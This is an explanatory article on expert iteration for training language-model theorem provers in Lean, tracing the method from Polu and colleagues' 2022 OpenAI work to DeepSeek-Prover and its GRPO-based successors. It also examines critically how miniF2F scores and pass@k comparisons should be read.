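# Expert iteration in formal theorem proving: from Polu et al. (2022) to DeepSeek-Prover

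## How a prover learns from its own checked proofs

In expert iteration, a language model learns to prove mathematical theorems from proofs it has written itself. The model makes many attempts at each of a large set of statements. A proof checker, an ordinary computer program, accepts or rejects each attempt, and the accepted proofs become training data for the next version of the model. At OpenAI, Polu, Han and colleagues (2022) applied the method to competition mathematics in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*. In 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek scaled it up with DeepSeek-Prover, whose training statements came from machine-translating several hundred thousand problems into formal language.

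Expert iteration is appealing because nobody has to write the proofs or grade them. Human-written formal proofs are scarce, while a checker can check as many proofs as the available computing power allows. Scores on the field's best-known test have since risen from under a third of the problems to nearly all of them. But larger models, longer searches and other training methods arrived in the same years, so working out how much of the rise is due to expert iteration takes some care.

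### What Lean checks

Lean is a proof assistant, a language for writing statements and proofs so that a computer can check them. OpenAI used the version called Lean 3, and DeepSeek used its successor, Lean 4. Mejari, Piga and Forgione (2026), in *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs*, start newcomers off with a theorem that takes two lines (one letter differs here):

```
example (x : ℝ) (h : x < 1) : 0 < 1 - x := by
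  linarith
```

The first line is the statement that for any real number x, if x is less than 1 (a hypothesis labeled `h`), then 1 − x is greater than 0. The second line proves it with a single tactic, a command that changes what is left to prove. This tactic, `linarith`, is an automatic routine for linear inequalities, and it completes the proof on its own. A more explicit proof uses two tactics. `rw [sub_pos]` rewrites the goal 0 < 1 − x as the equivalent x < 1, and `exact h` proves that goal by citing the hypothesis.

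Tactics can be large programs with bugs in them, but Lean's kernel, the small core that checks the finished proof, guards against those bugs. As the Lean language reference explains, every tactic produces a low-level proof object, and the kernel only checks these objects, so a faulty tactic cannot by itself make a false theorem pass. OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022) compares these objects to assembly code. The full checking pipeline also includes Lean's front end, which reads the model's text before the kernel runs, and scripts that read the output afterwards, so its reliability depends on more than the kernel's.

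An automatic training loop has to count any proof that contains `sorry` as a failure. The Lean community's *Mathlib Manual* describes `sorry` as a temporary placeholder for an incomplete proof. People use it to sketch a long argument and fill in the gaps later. It closes any goal, and Lean responds with a warning, not an error, so replacing `linarith` above with `sorry` would still produce no error.

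The lemma `sub_pos` comes from mathlib, Lean's main community library of formalized mathematics. New proofs cite mathlib's results, and models train on its human-written proofs to learn to write Lean before expert iteration begins. As training material for competition mathematics, the library is unbalanced, because it mostly holds general theorems and lemmas, with very few exercises, as Polu and colleagues point out.

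### The loop

The generic procedure needs a model that can already prove something, a set of statements without proofs, and a number of attempts k.

1. Sample k proof attempts for every statement in the set.
2. Run each attempt through the checking pipeline, which returns yes or no.
3. Add the accepted proofs to a growing store, drop duplicates, and discard the failures.
4. Fine-tune the model on the store (that is, continue its training on this narrower data), usually with human-written proofs mixed in.
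5. Go back to step 1 with the new model.

A prover can attempt a theorem by whole-proof generation, in which the model writes a complete proof in one pass, or by tactic-by-tactic search. In the search, a program keeps a list of open goals, samples several candidate tactics from the model for the most promising goal, runs them in the proof assistant, and adds any new goals to the list. The search ends when it finds a complete proof or uses up its budget.

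The filter in steps 2 and 3 has a compact description. Write $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the current model, together with its search if it uses one, produces proof $y$ for statement $x$. Let $V(x,y)$ equal 1 if the pipeline accepts the proof and 0 if it does not. The training target is then

$$q_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)\,V(x,y)}{s_\theta(x)}, \qquad s_\theta(x) = \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\,V(x,y).$$

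The target is the model's own distribution, restricted to proofs that pass and rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The quantity $s_\theta(x)$ is the chance that a single attempt at $x$ succeeds.

The formula shows some limits of the method. The filter accepts any valid proof, so if the model writes a clumsy proof ten times as often as an elegant one, the accepted samples keep that ratio until duplicates are removed. Easy statements are also overrepresented. With 64 attempts, a statement that the model solves half the time contributes 32 accepted proofs on average, while one that it solves 1% of the time contributes 0.64. Removing duplicates corrects part of this imbalance. The target does not exist when $s_\theta(x)$ is zero.

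### Why the spread of difficulty matters

If each attempt at a statement succeeds independently with probability s, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is $1-(1-s)^k$. For s = 1% and k = 64, this is $1 - 0.99^{64}$, or about 47%. The table extends the calculation to statements of other difficulties.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one proof in 64 attempts | Expected number solved out of 1,000 such statements |
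|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.9% | 999 |
| 1% | 47% | 474 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 62 |
| 0.01% | 0.6% | 6 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

A set containing only statements from the top row adds little new data after the first round, since the model has already solved nearly all of them, and a set from the bottom row yields none. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so the chance of success is certain to be exactly zero only for statements with no proof. But a statement that the model would solve once in a billion attempts is just as useless at any practical k.

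Suppose that fine-tuning on the first round's proofs makes the model ten times as likely to succeed on the harder statements. The group that started at 0.1% moves to 1%, and the next round solves about 474 of its thousand statements, up from 62. The group at 0.01% moves to 0.1% and begins to yield a useful number of proofs. Proofs at one level of difficulty can thus bring the next level within reach, but training would stall on a set that had easy statements and very hard ones with nothing in between.

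The tenfold gain is an assumption for the sake of the arithmetic. The formula guarantees a training target only for statements the model has already solved. Whether training on those helps the model prove other statements depends on how well it generalizes, which only experiments can show. Without retraining, making about 640 attempts instead of 64 would give the same 47% chance of proving a statement with a 0.1% success rate per attempt. A fair test of the loop therefore has to compare it with spending the same computing power on more attempts.

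### Scores and what they count

Provers are scored by pass@k, the share of problems solved by at least one of k attempts. Its expected value is the average of $1-(1-s)^k$ over the problems in the test, where $s$ is the prover's chance of solving a given problem in one attempt. Very different provers can have the same pass@k. A prover with a 1% chance on every problem has a pass@64 of about 47%, and so does a prover that always solves 47% of the problems and never solves the rest. Their pass@1 scores would be 1% and 47%, and only the first prover would improve with more attempts.

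What counts as one attempt in pass@k also varies. Zheng, Han and Polu (2021), in *MiniF2F*, counted a whole tactic search as one attempt, and each search could sample up to 2,048 tactics (16 for each of 128 goals). In whole-proof generation, one attempt is one complete candidate proof. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, warn that search budgets generally cannot be converted into a common pass@k, which makes many published comparisons less precise than they appear.

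Most provers report results on miniF2F, a benchmark that Zheng and colleagues introduced. It has 488 formalized problems, split evenly into validation and test sets. Of the 244 test problems, 80 come from the American AMC and AIME contests and the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Another 130 come from MATH, a collection of school-level competition exercises with five levels of difficulty, and the remaining 34 are custom additions. Geometry and combinatorics are largely missing because they were hard to formalize.

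A miniF2F score is also not equivalent to a score in a math contest. When a contest problem is to find all numbers with some property, the formal version usually includes the answer and requires only a proof of it, which can be much easier. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) found discrepancies between the formal and ordinary-language versions of more than half the problems.

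In 2021 the baseline language model of Zheng and colleagues solved 24.6% of the test half at pass@1 and 29.2% at pass@8. A search through a fixed list of Lean tactics, without a language model, solved 18.0%, so a fair part of the early scores came from Lean's own automation. Scores on the test now have little room to rise. Jiang and colleagues list a 2025 result of 243 problems out of 244, and *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) found that strong provers of similar size differ on fewer than ten problems.

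### From board games to proofs

The name "expert iteration" comes from *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017), which applied the method to the board game Hex. The "expert" was a tree search that explored thousands of continuations before choosing a move. The "apprentice" was a neural network that learned to predict the search's choices without searching. The trained network then guided the next search towards promising moves, which made the expert stronger and gave the apprentice better examples to copy. Starting from only the rules of Hex, the final program won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion program, when both ran 10,000 search iterations per move.

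*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) used a closely related scheme to train AlphaZero. The program played against itself, at first at random, and scored each game by the rules. The network learned to predict both the result and the search's preferred moves, and the updated network played the next games. Polu and colleagues credit expert iteration to this paper. An earlier paper led by Polu credits Anthony and colleagues, who describe AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, as an independent invention of the same algorithm.

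In the board-game version, tree search always returns a preferred move, so every position yields a training example, even in a lost game. Provers filter their attempts, and a failed attempt yields no proof to imitate, so the difficulty of the statements matters much more in theorem proving.

Polu and Sutskever (2020) connected the two fields in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*. Their prover, GPT-f, worked in Metamath, a proof language without high-level tactics, and they retrained it on proofs it had found for theorems in its training set. With the new proofs alone, a model with 160 million parameters improved from 34.8% to 38.3% of held-out theorems over two rounds, but one with 700 million improved only from 42.6% to 43.2%. The larger model reached 47.2% when it also learned to predict which goals the search would prove, which allowed it to learn from failed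 attempts too. These results suggest that the larger model gained more from better search guidance than from imitating its own proofs. However, the training data already contained human proofs of the theorems used for retraining, so the new proofs may have added little.

Two years later Polu and colleagues named two obstacles to repeating in theorem proving the success achieved in board games. One is that the set of possible moves is infinite. For example, one miniF2F problem asks for a proof that ab ≤ 1, given that a² + b² = 2. GPT-f's Lean version solved it with a single tactic, `nlinarith [sq_nonneg a, sq_nonneg b, sq_nonneg (a - b)]`. The useful hint is the last one, that (a − b)² is never negative, because expanding the square gives 2ab ≤ a² + b² = 2. The expression a − b doesn't appear in the problem, so the prover had to produce it from infinitely many candidates. The search with a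 fixed list of tactics failed on this problem because it lacked such hints. Polu and Sutskever had already proposed addressing this by sampling moves from a language model, which can write new expressions.

The other obstacle is that a prover has no opponent. In self-play, the opponent also starts as a beginner and improves as fast as the player does, so the games stay at a useful level of difficulty. A prover works on a fixed statement, and if that statement is too hard, there is no obvious way to turn it into easier ones to practise on first. The loop is then in the situation shown in the bottom row of the table.

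Polu and colleagues argued that self-play mainly supplies a curriculum, and that a suitable collection of problems could do the same. They called for a statement curriculum, a set of statements without proofs, varied enough in difficulty that solving some makes others reachable. Someone still has to write the statements, but this takes a trained person about 15 minutes each, according to Zheng and colleagues, while a full formal proof usually takes far longer. If the argument holds, continued improvement depends largely on producing enough suitable statements. Polu and colleagues wrote part of their curriculum by hand and suggested that machine translation from ordinary mathematical language might eventually provide the rest.

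## What OpenAI's controlled comparisons showed in 2022

If a prover mainly needs a good supply of statements, training on its own proofs should work better than only making more attempts, and a better set of statements should improve the results. Polu and colleagues tested both predictions using mathlib theorems, machine-generated inequalities, and hand-formalized exercises. They kept the model size and search settings the same throughout, so their results are better evidence about the expert iteration loop than a comparison between unrelated provers would be.

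### The prover and its search

The model has 774 million parameters. OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of web text, then on 72 billion tokens of technical material such as Python code and mathematics papers. At each step of a proof, the model receives the theorem's name and Lean's description of the remaining goals, and writes the next tactic. The name roughly indicates where the theorem appears in mathlib, which matters because a proof can only use results available at that point in the library.

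OpenAI ran the tactics through *lean-gym*, a small program it wrote to connect Lean to outside software. The command `init_search` opens a theorem and returns the starting goal, and `run_tac` applies a tactic and returns the remaining goals. This is much like deleting a proof in a Lean editor and rebuilding it line by line. OpenAI's previous Lean prover ran its search inside Lean, which made the search hard to modify or spread over many machines. With lean-gym, thousands of searches could run in parallel.

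Each search expanded up to 512 goals and sampled 8 tactics for each, for a maximum of 4,096 tactics. Polu and Sutskever's earlier search chose the next goal by the combined probability of the tactics leading to it, which favored shallow goals because each further tactic lowered the probability. The 2022 prover instead chose goals using a learned estimate of how long the rest of the proof would be.

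For this estimate, the model assigns probabilities to 11 buckets, numbered 0 to 10. Bucket 0 stands for goals with no known proof, bucket 1 for proofs of more than 20 steps, and buckets 2 to 10 for progressively shorter proofs. With $p_b(g)$ as the probability of bucket $b$ for goal $g$, and $\#B$ as the number of buckets, the paper defines the goal's value as

$$v(g) = \frac{1}{\#B}\sum_{b=0}^{10} b\,p_b(g).$$

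The search expands the goals with the highest values first. The printed formula divides by 11, so a goal that certainly belongs in bucket 10 gets the value 10/11. The paper's own example gives that goal a value of 1, which requires dividing by 10. The error doesn't affect the search order, since both versions rank the goals the same way. Using the length estimate worked only slightly better than using a simpler estimate of whether the search would prove the goal at all, with 56.3% of mathlib's validation theorems proved at pass@1 against 55.6%.

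### The starting models and the training rounds

The first model, θ₀, learned from human proofs in mathlib and from auxiliary tasks, such as predicting the next lemma, taken from *Proof Artifact Co-training for Theorem Proving with Language Models* (2021). Under the same search settings, it proved 48.5% of the validation theorems, compared with 48.4% for that paper's prover.

θ₀ had no examples from which to learn proof lengths. OpenAI therefore ran it once on each of about 25,000 mathlib training theorems, kept the successful searches, and fine-tuned θ₀ on them together with the human proofs. The result was θ₁, the baseline for most of the comparisons. It had thus already trained on one batch of machine-written proofs, so gains measured from θ₁ leave out whatever that first batch contributed. Pass@1 on the validation theorems rose from 46.7% for θ₀ to 56.3% for θ₁, but the new proofs and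 the better search guidance arrived together, and the experiment does not separate them. On the validation half of miniF2F, pass@1 barely moved, from 28.4% to 28.5%.

OpenAI then ran eight rounds of the loop. In each round, they fine-tuned θ₀, rather than the latest model, in a single pass over the human proofs and all the successful searches so far. Restarting from θ₀ keeps the number of passes over old proofs from growing with every round. Polu and colleagues also removed duplicates across all rounds, which they found important for keeping the procedure stable.

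A successful search usually visits many goals that it never proves. OpenAI put these in bucket 0 as negative examples, although some may have been provable with more search. *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample, Lachaux and colleagues, 2022) tested a similar practice in a prover built at Meta. The usual method gave each unfinished goal a partial score based on the search so far, and the prover solved 78.1% of a set of 160 mathematical identities. When all unproved goals were scored as zero, it solved 63.1%, fewer than the 65.6% it solved with no learned estimate. On Metamath theorems the difference was a point or less. OpenAI's negative labels may have held its prover back too, but such different results make it hard to guess by how much.

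### Mathlib: training against more attempts

The first experiment used only the mathlib training theorems, with one search per theorem in each round. After eight rounds, pass@1 rose from 56.3% to 62.6% on the validation theorems and from 56.5% to 63.0% on the test theorems. Progress slowed, following a roughly logarithmic curve. A logarithmic curve from θ₁ to the final model, θ₉, rises about two percentage points each time the model's index doubles, so the next two points would take about nine more rounds.

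The training data already contained a human proof of every theorem in the set, so it is somewhat surprising that the loop helped at all. Polu and colleagues suggest that the prover gained from finding different proofs of the same theorems and from solving slightly harder ones each time. The number of training theorems it could prove grew from 17,390 to 19,476, while the average proof shrank from 4.8 to 4.0 steps. One of the new proofs shows that the product of several numbers' inverses is the inverse of their product. The human proof has a separate case for when one of the numbers is zero, whereas the model's proof uses induction, including one more number at each step.

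To compare retraining with extra attempts, OpenAI ran 16 searches on each validation theorem in every round of expert iteration and counted the theorem as solved if any search so far had proved it. A second run did the same without retraining θ₁. Expert iteration solved more theorems, but it also used more compute, both to search for proofs of the training theorems and to retrain. Polu and colleagues therefore fitted a curve to the second run's results and shifted it to estimate how many validation theorems θ₁ would have solved if all the extra compute had gone into these searches. The number solved by expert iteration still rose substantially faster than this estimate.

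The adjusted line is an extrapolation, since nobody ran θ₁ for that long. The loop's running total also combines proofs from several models, which may solve different theorems, so some of its advantage could come from variety. That cannot explain the whole gain, because θ₉ alone solved 75.8% of the validation theorems at pass@64, compared with 72.0% for θ₁.

Lample and colleagues ran a more direct control in Metamath. With the same number of attempts, a fixed model leveled off at 66% of the validation theorems, while a model that kept training on its own searches had passed 74% after seven days. The second model trained on the same theorems it was scored on. On theorems not used for training, their main run raised pass@8 from 55.8% to 65.6%. Their provers received an updated model every five minutes, and in a separate test on identities, frequent updates worked better than occasional ones.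 The comparison is therefore stronger evidence for learning from checked proofs in general than for OpenAI's particular schedule.

### Inequalities of graded difficulty

In mathlib the loop always had human proofs to build on, and nobody had graded the theorems by difficulty. The second experiment addressed both problems with a program that generates inequalities. The program starts from well-known results such as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and combines them up to six times. The number of combinations, called the depth, was the main source of difficulty. One example at depth 0 is

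$$2a(a-68) \le (a-68)^2 + a^2,$$

which is the familiar fact that 2xy ≤ x² + y², with x = a and y = a − 68. An example at depth 4 has six variables and combines three named inequalities with several smaller steps.

OpenAI generated 5,600 inequalities without proofs, 800 at each depth from 0 to 6. It also wrote proofs for 100 separate inequalities at depth 1 to teach the model the format. The loop then trained the model on mathlib and the 5,600 inequalities together, again with one search per statement in each round. The model eventually proved 6 of the 800 inequalities at depth 6, although OpenAI had given it no example proof at that depth. Repeated sampling from the starting model proved none of them.

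This is the paper's clearest evidence that solving easier statements can help a model prove harder ones. But the numbers are small, and Polu and colleagues overstate the result by calling depth 6 "completely out of reach" of sampling alone. If the sampling run lasted about as many rounds as the loop, it made some 7,000 attempts at depth 6. Zero successes in that many attempts suggest an average success rate below about 0.04%, which could still yield a few proofs in a much longer run.

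The inequalities also form an unusually favorable curriculum. The generator builds deep inequalities from the same few components as shallow ones, so a technique that works at one depth is likely to help at the next. Techniques that solve easier contest problems may not help with harder ones.

### Contest problems

For the third experiment, OpenAI formalized 327 exercises by hand. 302 came from two textbooks on preparing for American contests, and 25 came from the hardest level of MATH's training set. Polu and colleagues checked that none of them appeared in miniF2F. In each round, the model attempted each exercise eight times and each mathlib theorem and generated inequality once. By the end it had solved 100 of the 327 exercises, which Polu and colleagues took as a sign that the set had too few problems of intermediate difficulty.

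OpenAI announced a score of 41.2% on miniF2F, up from the previous best of 29.3%. Both are pass@8 scores on the validation half. The paper's other results make it possible to break down the 11.9-point difference.

| Prover | Score at pass@8 | Difference from the row above | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues' baseline | 29.3% | | |
| θ₀ with the baseline's search settings | 31.8% | 2.5 | New pretraining and a newer version of mathlib |
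| θ₀ with OpenAI's search settings | 33.6% | 1.8 | Up to twice as many tactics per search |
| θ₁ | 35.5% | 1.9 | Length estimates and a first batch of its own proofs |
| Loop on mathlib | 38.3% | 2.8 | Eight rounds of training |
| Loop on the full curriculum | 41.2% | 2.9 | Inequalities and exercises added to the training set |

The eight rounds account for 5.7 points, a little under half of the announced gain. The last row is a separate run that also began from the starting models, so the 2.9 points measure the effect of changing the set of statements. OpenAI did not report a run with the exercises alone, so this effect cannot be divided between the inequalities and the exercises.

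The full curriculum also required more searching, about 33,200 attempts per round compared with 25,000 for mathlib alone. As a control, OpenAI ran the mathlib loop with two attempts per theorem, or about 50,000 per round. Polu and colleagues credited the new statements with the improvement, but they published the control's result only as a curve, without a score, so readers cannot subtract the effect of extra attempts from the 2.9 points.

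The gains on the test half were smaller. At pass@64, θ₁ solved 33.6%, the mathlib loop 35.2% and the full curriculum 36.6%. The full curriculum therefore solved about seven more of the 244 problems than θ₁. With so few problems, a score near 36% has a standard error of about three points. Comparing two models on the same problems is less noisy, and the full curriculum also scored higher at pass@1 and pass@8, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

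Lample and colleagues found a somewhat larger effect when they trained their own prover on mathlib and the same 327 exercises. Its score on the test half at pass@64 rose from 35.3% before this training to 38.9% after one day and 40.6% after seven. Their prover uses a different search method, so it is hard to compare directly with OpenAI's, but training on checked proofs also improved its results on new contest problems.

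### The two olympiad problems

Across the two halves of miniF2F, OpenAI's models solved 34 problems from the AMC 12, AIME and IMO contests. Only models that had been through the loop solved eight of these, including both problems from the IMO. One of the two, from 1964, concerns the sides a, b and c of a triangle. With the terms rearranged, it asks for a proof that

$$a^2(b+c) + b^2(c+a) + c^2(a+b) \le a^3 + b^3 + c^3 + 3abc.$$

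The proof that Polu and colleagues print is a single tactic, shown here without a redundant fourth hint:

```
nlinarith [sq_nonneg (b - a), sq_nonneg (c - b), sq_nonneg (a - c)]
```

As in GPT-f's proof that ab ≤ 1, the hints are squares, here of the differences between the sides. They are useful because the right side of the inequality minus the left equals

$$\tfrac12\left[(b+c-a)(b-c)^2 + (c+a-b)(c-a)^2 + (a+b-c)(a-b)^2\right].$$

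In a triangle, any two sides together are longer than the third, so every term in the brackets is at least zero. The tactic `nlinarith` can multiply known inequalities together and search for a combination that proves the goal. A human solution on the web page *IMO 1964* instead uses the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, and shows that the result holds for any non-negative a, b and c, even if they are not the sides of a triangle.

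The other problem, from 1961, is much weaker in its formal version. In the original, contestants must solve the equations x + y + z = a, x² + y² + z² = b² and xy = z², and find the conditions on a and b under which x, y and z are distinct positive numbers. The formal version states the conditions (a > 0 and b² < a² < 3b²) and requires only a proof that they follow from the equations when x, y and z are distinct and positive. The prover therefore did not have to solve the system or find the conditions, though its proof still needed a well-chosen hint.

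Some of the other proofs contain a mathematical idea that Lean's automation could not have produced. The formal version of one AMC problem requires a proof that ((n+2)! − (n+1)!)/n! is always a perfect square. The model supplied n + 1 as the square root and used Lean's algebra tactics to verify it. OpenAI's announcement also showed a proof built around the number 0, but a mistake in that problem's formal statement had made its hypotheses contradictory.

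### Cost, limits and model size

Training on the full curriculum took about 2,000 A100-days, equivalent to running 2,000 Nvidia A100 chips for one day. A single proof search took about 0.1 A100-hours, so the eight rounds of searching account for roughly 1,100 of those A100-days. Whether the training was worthwhile depends on how many theorems the prover later attempts.

On the validation half of miniF2F, θ₁ solved 41.2% of the problems with 64 attempts at each, the same score that the fully trained model reached with 8. The extra 56 attempts on each of the 244 problems would take only about 57 A100-days, far less compute than training needed to reach that score on this benchmark. At these rates, the attempts saved by training would make up for its compute after about 8,600 statements. Training also raised the score with 64 attempts to 47.3%. OpenAI drew its compute-adjusted line only for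 mathlib, so it is unclear how θ₁ would have done on miniF2F with a further 2,000 A100-days of searching, enough for almost 2,000 more attempts per problem.

According to Polu and colleagues, the prover's main limitation was that it could not reliably chain more than two or three non-trivial steps of reasoning. OpenAI acknowledged that the prover was still very far from matching the best students. More recent systems have scored much higher, even on modest budgets. *NanoProof* (2026), an open Lean 4 prover, solved 50.8% of the test half at pass@16.

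Because every model in the main experiments had 774 million parameters, the gains between θ₁ and the final models cannot come from a larger network. The experiments do not show whether the loop helps much larger or smaller models as much. It may not, since retraining helped the smaller of two models far more in Polu and Sutskever's earlier Metamath experiments. Polu and colleagues briefly tried other sizes but did not publish the scores. They report that larger models consistently had a higher pass@1, but that a smaller model often scored better in the end with the same computing power, because it could make more attempts.

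## What the training reports of DeepSeek-Prover and later provers show

OpenAI's curriculum included 327 exercises that people had formalized by hand. DeepSeek instead used autoformalization, the machine translation of ordinary-language problems into Lean, and ended up with about 700,000 statements. The reports on DeepSeek-Prover and its successors describe much larger training runs than OpenAI's and much higher scores. But they are weaker evidence about expert iteration, because the model, the data and the training method usually changed at the same time.

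### From web pages to Lean statements

For *DeepSeek-Prover*, Xin, Guo and colleagues (2024) collected 869,659 problems from online exercises, exams and competitions, mostly in algebra and number theory. One 7-billion-parameter model then translated the problems into Lean, graded the translations and tried to prove them. The model had been trained on 120 billion tokens of mathematical text but was poor at translating into Lean, so the team first fine-tuned it on mathlib statements paired with ordinary-language descriptions written by GPT-4.

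Many of the translations were too simple to be useful. The model graded each one on a five-step scale from "excellent" to "poor", and the team dropped the two lowest grades. The grading prompt looks badly suited to school problems, since its criteria include relevance to current research and links to other fields, but the grading still helped somewhat. With equal amounts of training data, a model trained on proofs of statements from the top three grades scored 42.6% on the test half of miniF2F, compared with 38.1% for one trained on proofs of statements from the bottom two.

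The next filter removed statements with contradictory hypotheses. Anything follows from a contradiction, so such statements are provable, but their proofs have nothing to do with the original problem. To find them, the model tried to prove `False` from the hypotheses alone. Here is the paper's example, with the variables renamed:

```
example (t : ℝ)
    (h : ∀ z : ℂ, z^2 = -1 ∧ z^3 = -1 ∧ z^6 = 1)
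    (k : Real.tan t = 2 * Real.sqrt 3) :
    False := by simpa using h 1
```

Hypothesis `h` is stated for every complex number z, but setting z = 1 gives 1 = −1, and this contradiction completes the proof. The translation's original conclusion, t = 5π/3, conflicts with `k` because the tangent of 5π/3 is −√3, so only the contradiction in `h` made the statement provable.

After both filters, 712,073 statements remained, but Xin, Guo and colleagues observed that at least 20% of them were still incorrect. A prover would waste all its attempts on a false statement, so theirs tried to prove each statement and its negation in parallel, and stopped when it proved either one. Proofs of negations also became training data, so a statement that did not match the original problem could still yield a valid theorem.

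The negated version keeps the hypotheses and reverses only the conclusion, so this method misses claims that hold for some values and fail for others. One such claim, from the paper's own examples, states that D² = 154 whenever a, b and c are nonzero, where D is the determinant of the matrix with rows (a, b, c), (1, 4, 9) and (3, 1, 2). Xin, Guo and colleagues offer it as the corrected version of a faulty translation, but a = b = c = 1 gives D = 13 and D² = 169. Other values do give 154, so the negated version is false too, and a prover would use up its attempts on both.

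Bad translations accumulate among the statements that no prover solves. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (Lin, Tang et al., 2025) reports that people checked a sample of unsolved problems from existing Lean datasets and found over 80% incorrectly formalized. A loop that keeps retrying unsolved statements may therefore use much of its computing power on statements that have no proof.

### What the retraining rounds added

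DeepSeek-Prover generated whole proofs. After each round of expert iteration, DeepSeek repeated the entire process with the new model, including the translation, and stopped when the gains became marginal. The final dataset had about 8 million statement-proof pairs, 11 times the number of statements that passed the filters. Xin, Guo and colleagues do not explain the difference, but repeated translation of the same problems may account for some of it.

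| Round | miniF2F validation, pass@128 | miniF2F test, pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.1% | 34.0% |
| 1 | 45.1% | 39.3% |
| 2 | 49.2% | 41.4% |
| 3 | 54.5% | 45.1% |
| 4 | 59.4% | 46.3% |

The validation score rose by 21.3 points. The grading step used problems from the validation half as examples, which may have biased the training data towards that half. The test score rose by 12.3 points, or 30 problems, and the last round added only three of those. *OptProver* (2026), which describes a prover for optimization problems, reports a similar slowdown, with the largest gain in the first round.

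The loop's contribution to the 12.3-point gain is hard to tell because each round added both proofs and newly translated statements, and there was no control like OpenAI's compute-adjusted line, in which the round 0 model makes more attempts. The final model gained little from extra attempts, scoring 46.3% with 64 and 50.0% with 65,536. If the round 0 model also gained this little, sampling alone could not have matched the retraining, but the paper does not show how that model's score changes with more attempts.

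DeepSeek also trained models on different amounts of the finished dataset. Going from 100,000 proofs to all 8 million raised the test score only from 37.7% to 40.2%, so quantity seems to explain little of the gain. However, the round 4 model scored 46.3% with the same number of attempts, and the paper does not explain why it scored six points higher than the model trained on all 8 million proofs. That difference is half as large as the loop's whole gain, so comparisons across these experiments can only be rough.

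DeepSeek also compared its translated statements with mathlib as training data. The base model solved 27.5% of the miniF2F test problems at pass@128. Training on mathlib raised this to 31.2%, and training on proofs of the translated statements, which had 13 times as many tokens as mathlib, raised it to 42.6%. The extra tokens don't fully explain the difference, because training on just 10,000 of the synthetic proofs raised the score to 32.0%. However, those 10,000 came from the finished dataset, so they include proofs found by retrained models. They also resemble miniF2F's contest problems far more than mathlib's general theorems do.

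### Reinforcement learning joins the loop

*DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (Xin, Ren and colleagues, 2024) kept expert iteration for collecting training proofs and added a tree search and reinforcement learning. The tree search cuts a failed proof at its first error, gives the model the goals remaining at that point, and lets it continue from there. The reinforcement learning uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of proofs for each statement, gives each proof a reward of 1 if Lean accepts it and 0 if not, and compares each reward with the group's average. GRPO then adjusts the model in small steps, making proofs with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

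The weight of a proof in this update is its advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)},$$

where $r_i$ is its reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. V1.5 used groups of 32. If 8 of the 32 proofs pass, each of them gets an advantage of about 1.7. If only one passes, it gets about 5.6. GRPO thus learns from failures, which expert iteration discards, and gives each success on a hard statement more weight. When all of the proofs pass or none do, every advantage is zero and the statement teaches the model nothing, so V1.5 used about 4,500 statements of moderate difficulty.

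On the miniF2F test half at pass@128, V1.5's base model scored 29.7%. Fine-tuning on 9.6 million sequences raised this to 50.4%, and GRPO then raised it to 51.6%. Fine-tuning gave a much larger gain, but its data did not come from expert iteration alone. A model with 236 billion parameters had added comments to the proofs explaining the reasoning, and the data also included the validation halves of miniF2F and of ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate textbook problems. On ProofNet's test half, GRPO raised the score from 15.9% to 18.2%. At larger budgets, tree search raised V1.5's best miniF2F result from 60.2% to 63.5%.

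Polu and colleagues (2022) saw no obvious way to turn a statement that is too hard into easier ones. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, used a large general model, DeepSeek-V3, to do this. DeepSeek-V3 sketched each proof as a series of intermediate claims, with `sorry` in place of their proofs. A prover with 7 billion parameters then tried to prove the claims one at a time, using the earlier ones as hypotheses. If it proved all of them, the proofs were combined into a complete proof of the original statement.

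Ren and colleagues ran expert iteration on problems still unsolved after earlier rounds and on the intermediate claims, which served as extra statements. This trained V2's direct mode, which writes Lean without reasoning first. For a second mode that reasons at length, they collected hundreds of problems that the small prover could solve only in pieces, and paired each assembled proof with DeepSeek-V3's reasoning. They fine-tuned a model with 671 billion parameters on both kinds of data and then applied GRPO. The reasoning mode solved 82.4% of the miniF2F test half with 32 attempts and 88.9% with 8,192. The direct mode solved 73.8% and 78.3%. (Some of the proofs first credited to V2 on another benchmark turned out to be invalid.)

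Comparing the two modes does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning relative to expert iteration, because the modes differ in other ways too. The reasoning mode also learned from DeepSeek-V3's reasoning, and it writes about 6,750 tokens per attempt, compared with 760 for the direct mode. Both modes use the same weights, so GRPO may have changed the direct mode as well. Extra computing power alone does not explain the reasoning mode's advantage, since 1,024 direct attempts use over three times as many tokens as 32 reasoning attempts but solve fewer problems (76.7%). Reasoning before writing a proof clearly helps, but V2's results cannot show how much of that skill came from GRPO and how much from imitating DeepSeek-V3.

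### What reinforcement learning changes

*Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) tested GRPO more directly. It took the V1.5 model from just before reinforcement learning and trained it with GRPO on 9,600 theorems, mostly machine-translated problems that earlier provers had solved. On 200 held-out theorems, the training clearly improved pass@k for k between 1 and 16, but the trained model did worse than the original at the largest numbers of attempts, up to 512.

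The team then found that GRPO had often raised the probability of correct proofs that were already likely, but almost never that of the rarest ones. Those rare proofs matter most when a prover makes many attempts. If a theorem's success rate rises by a fifth, from 50% to 60%, pass@512 stays at practically 100%. The same relative increase from 0.1% to 0.12% raises pass@512 from 40% to 46%.

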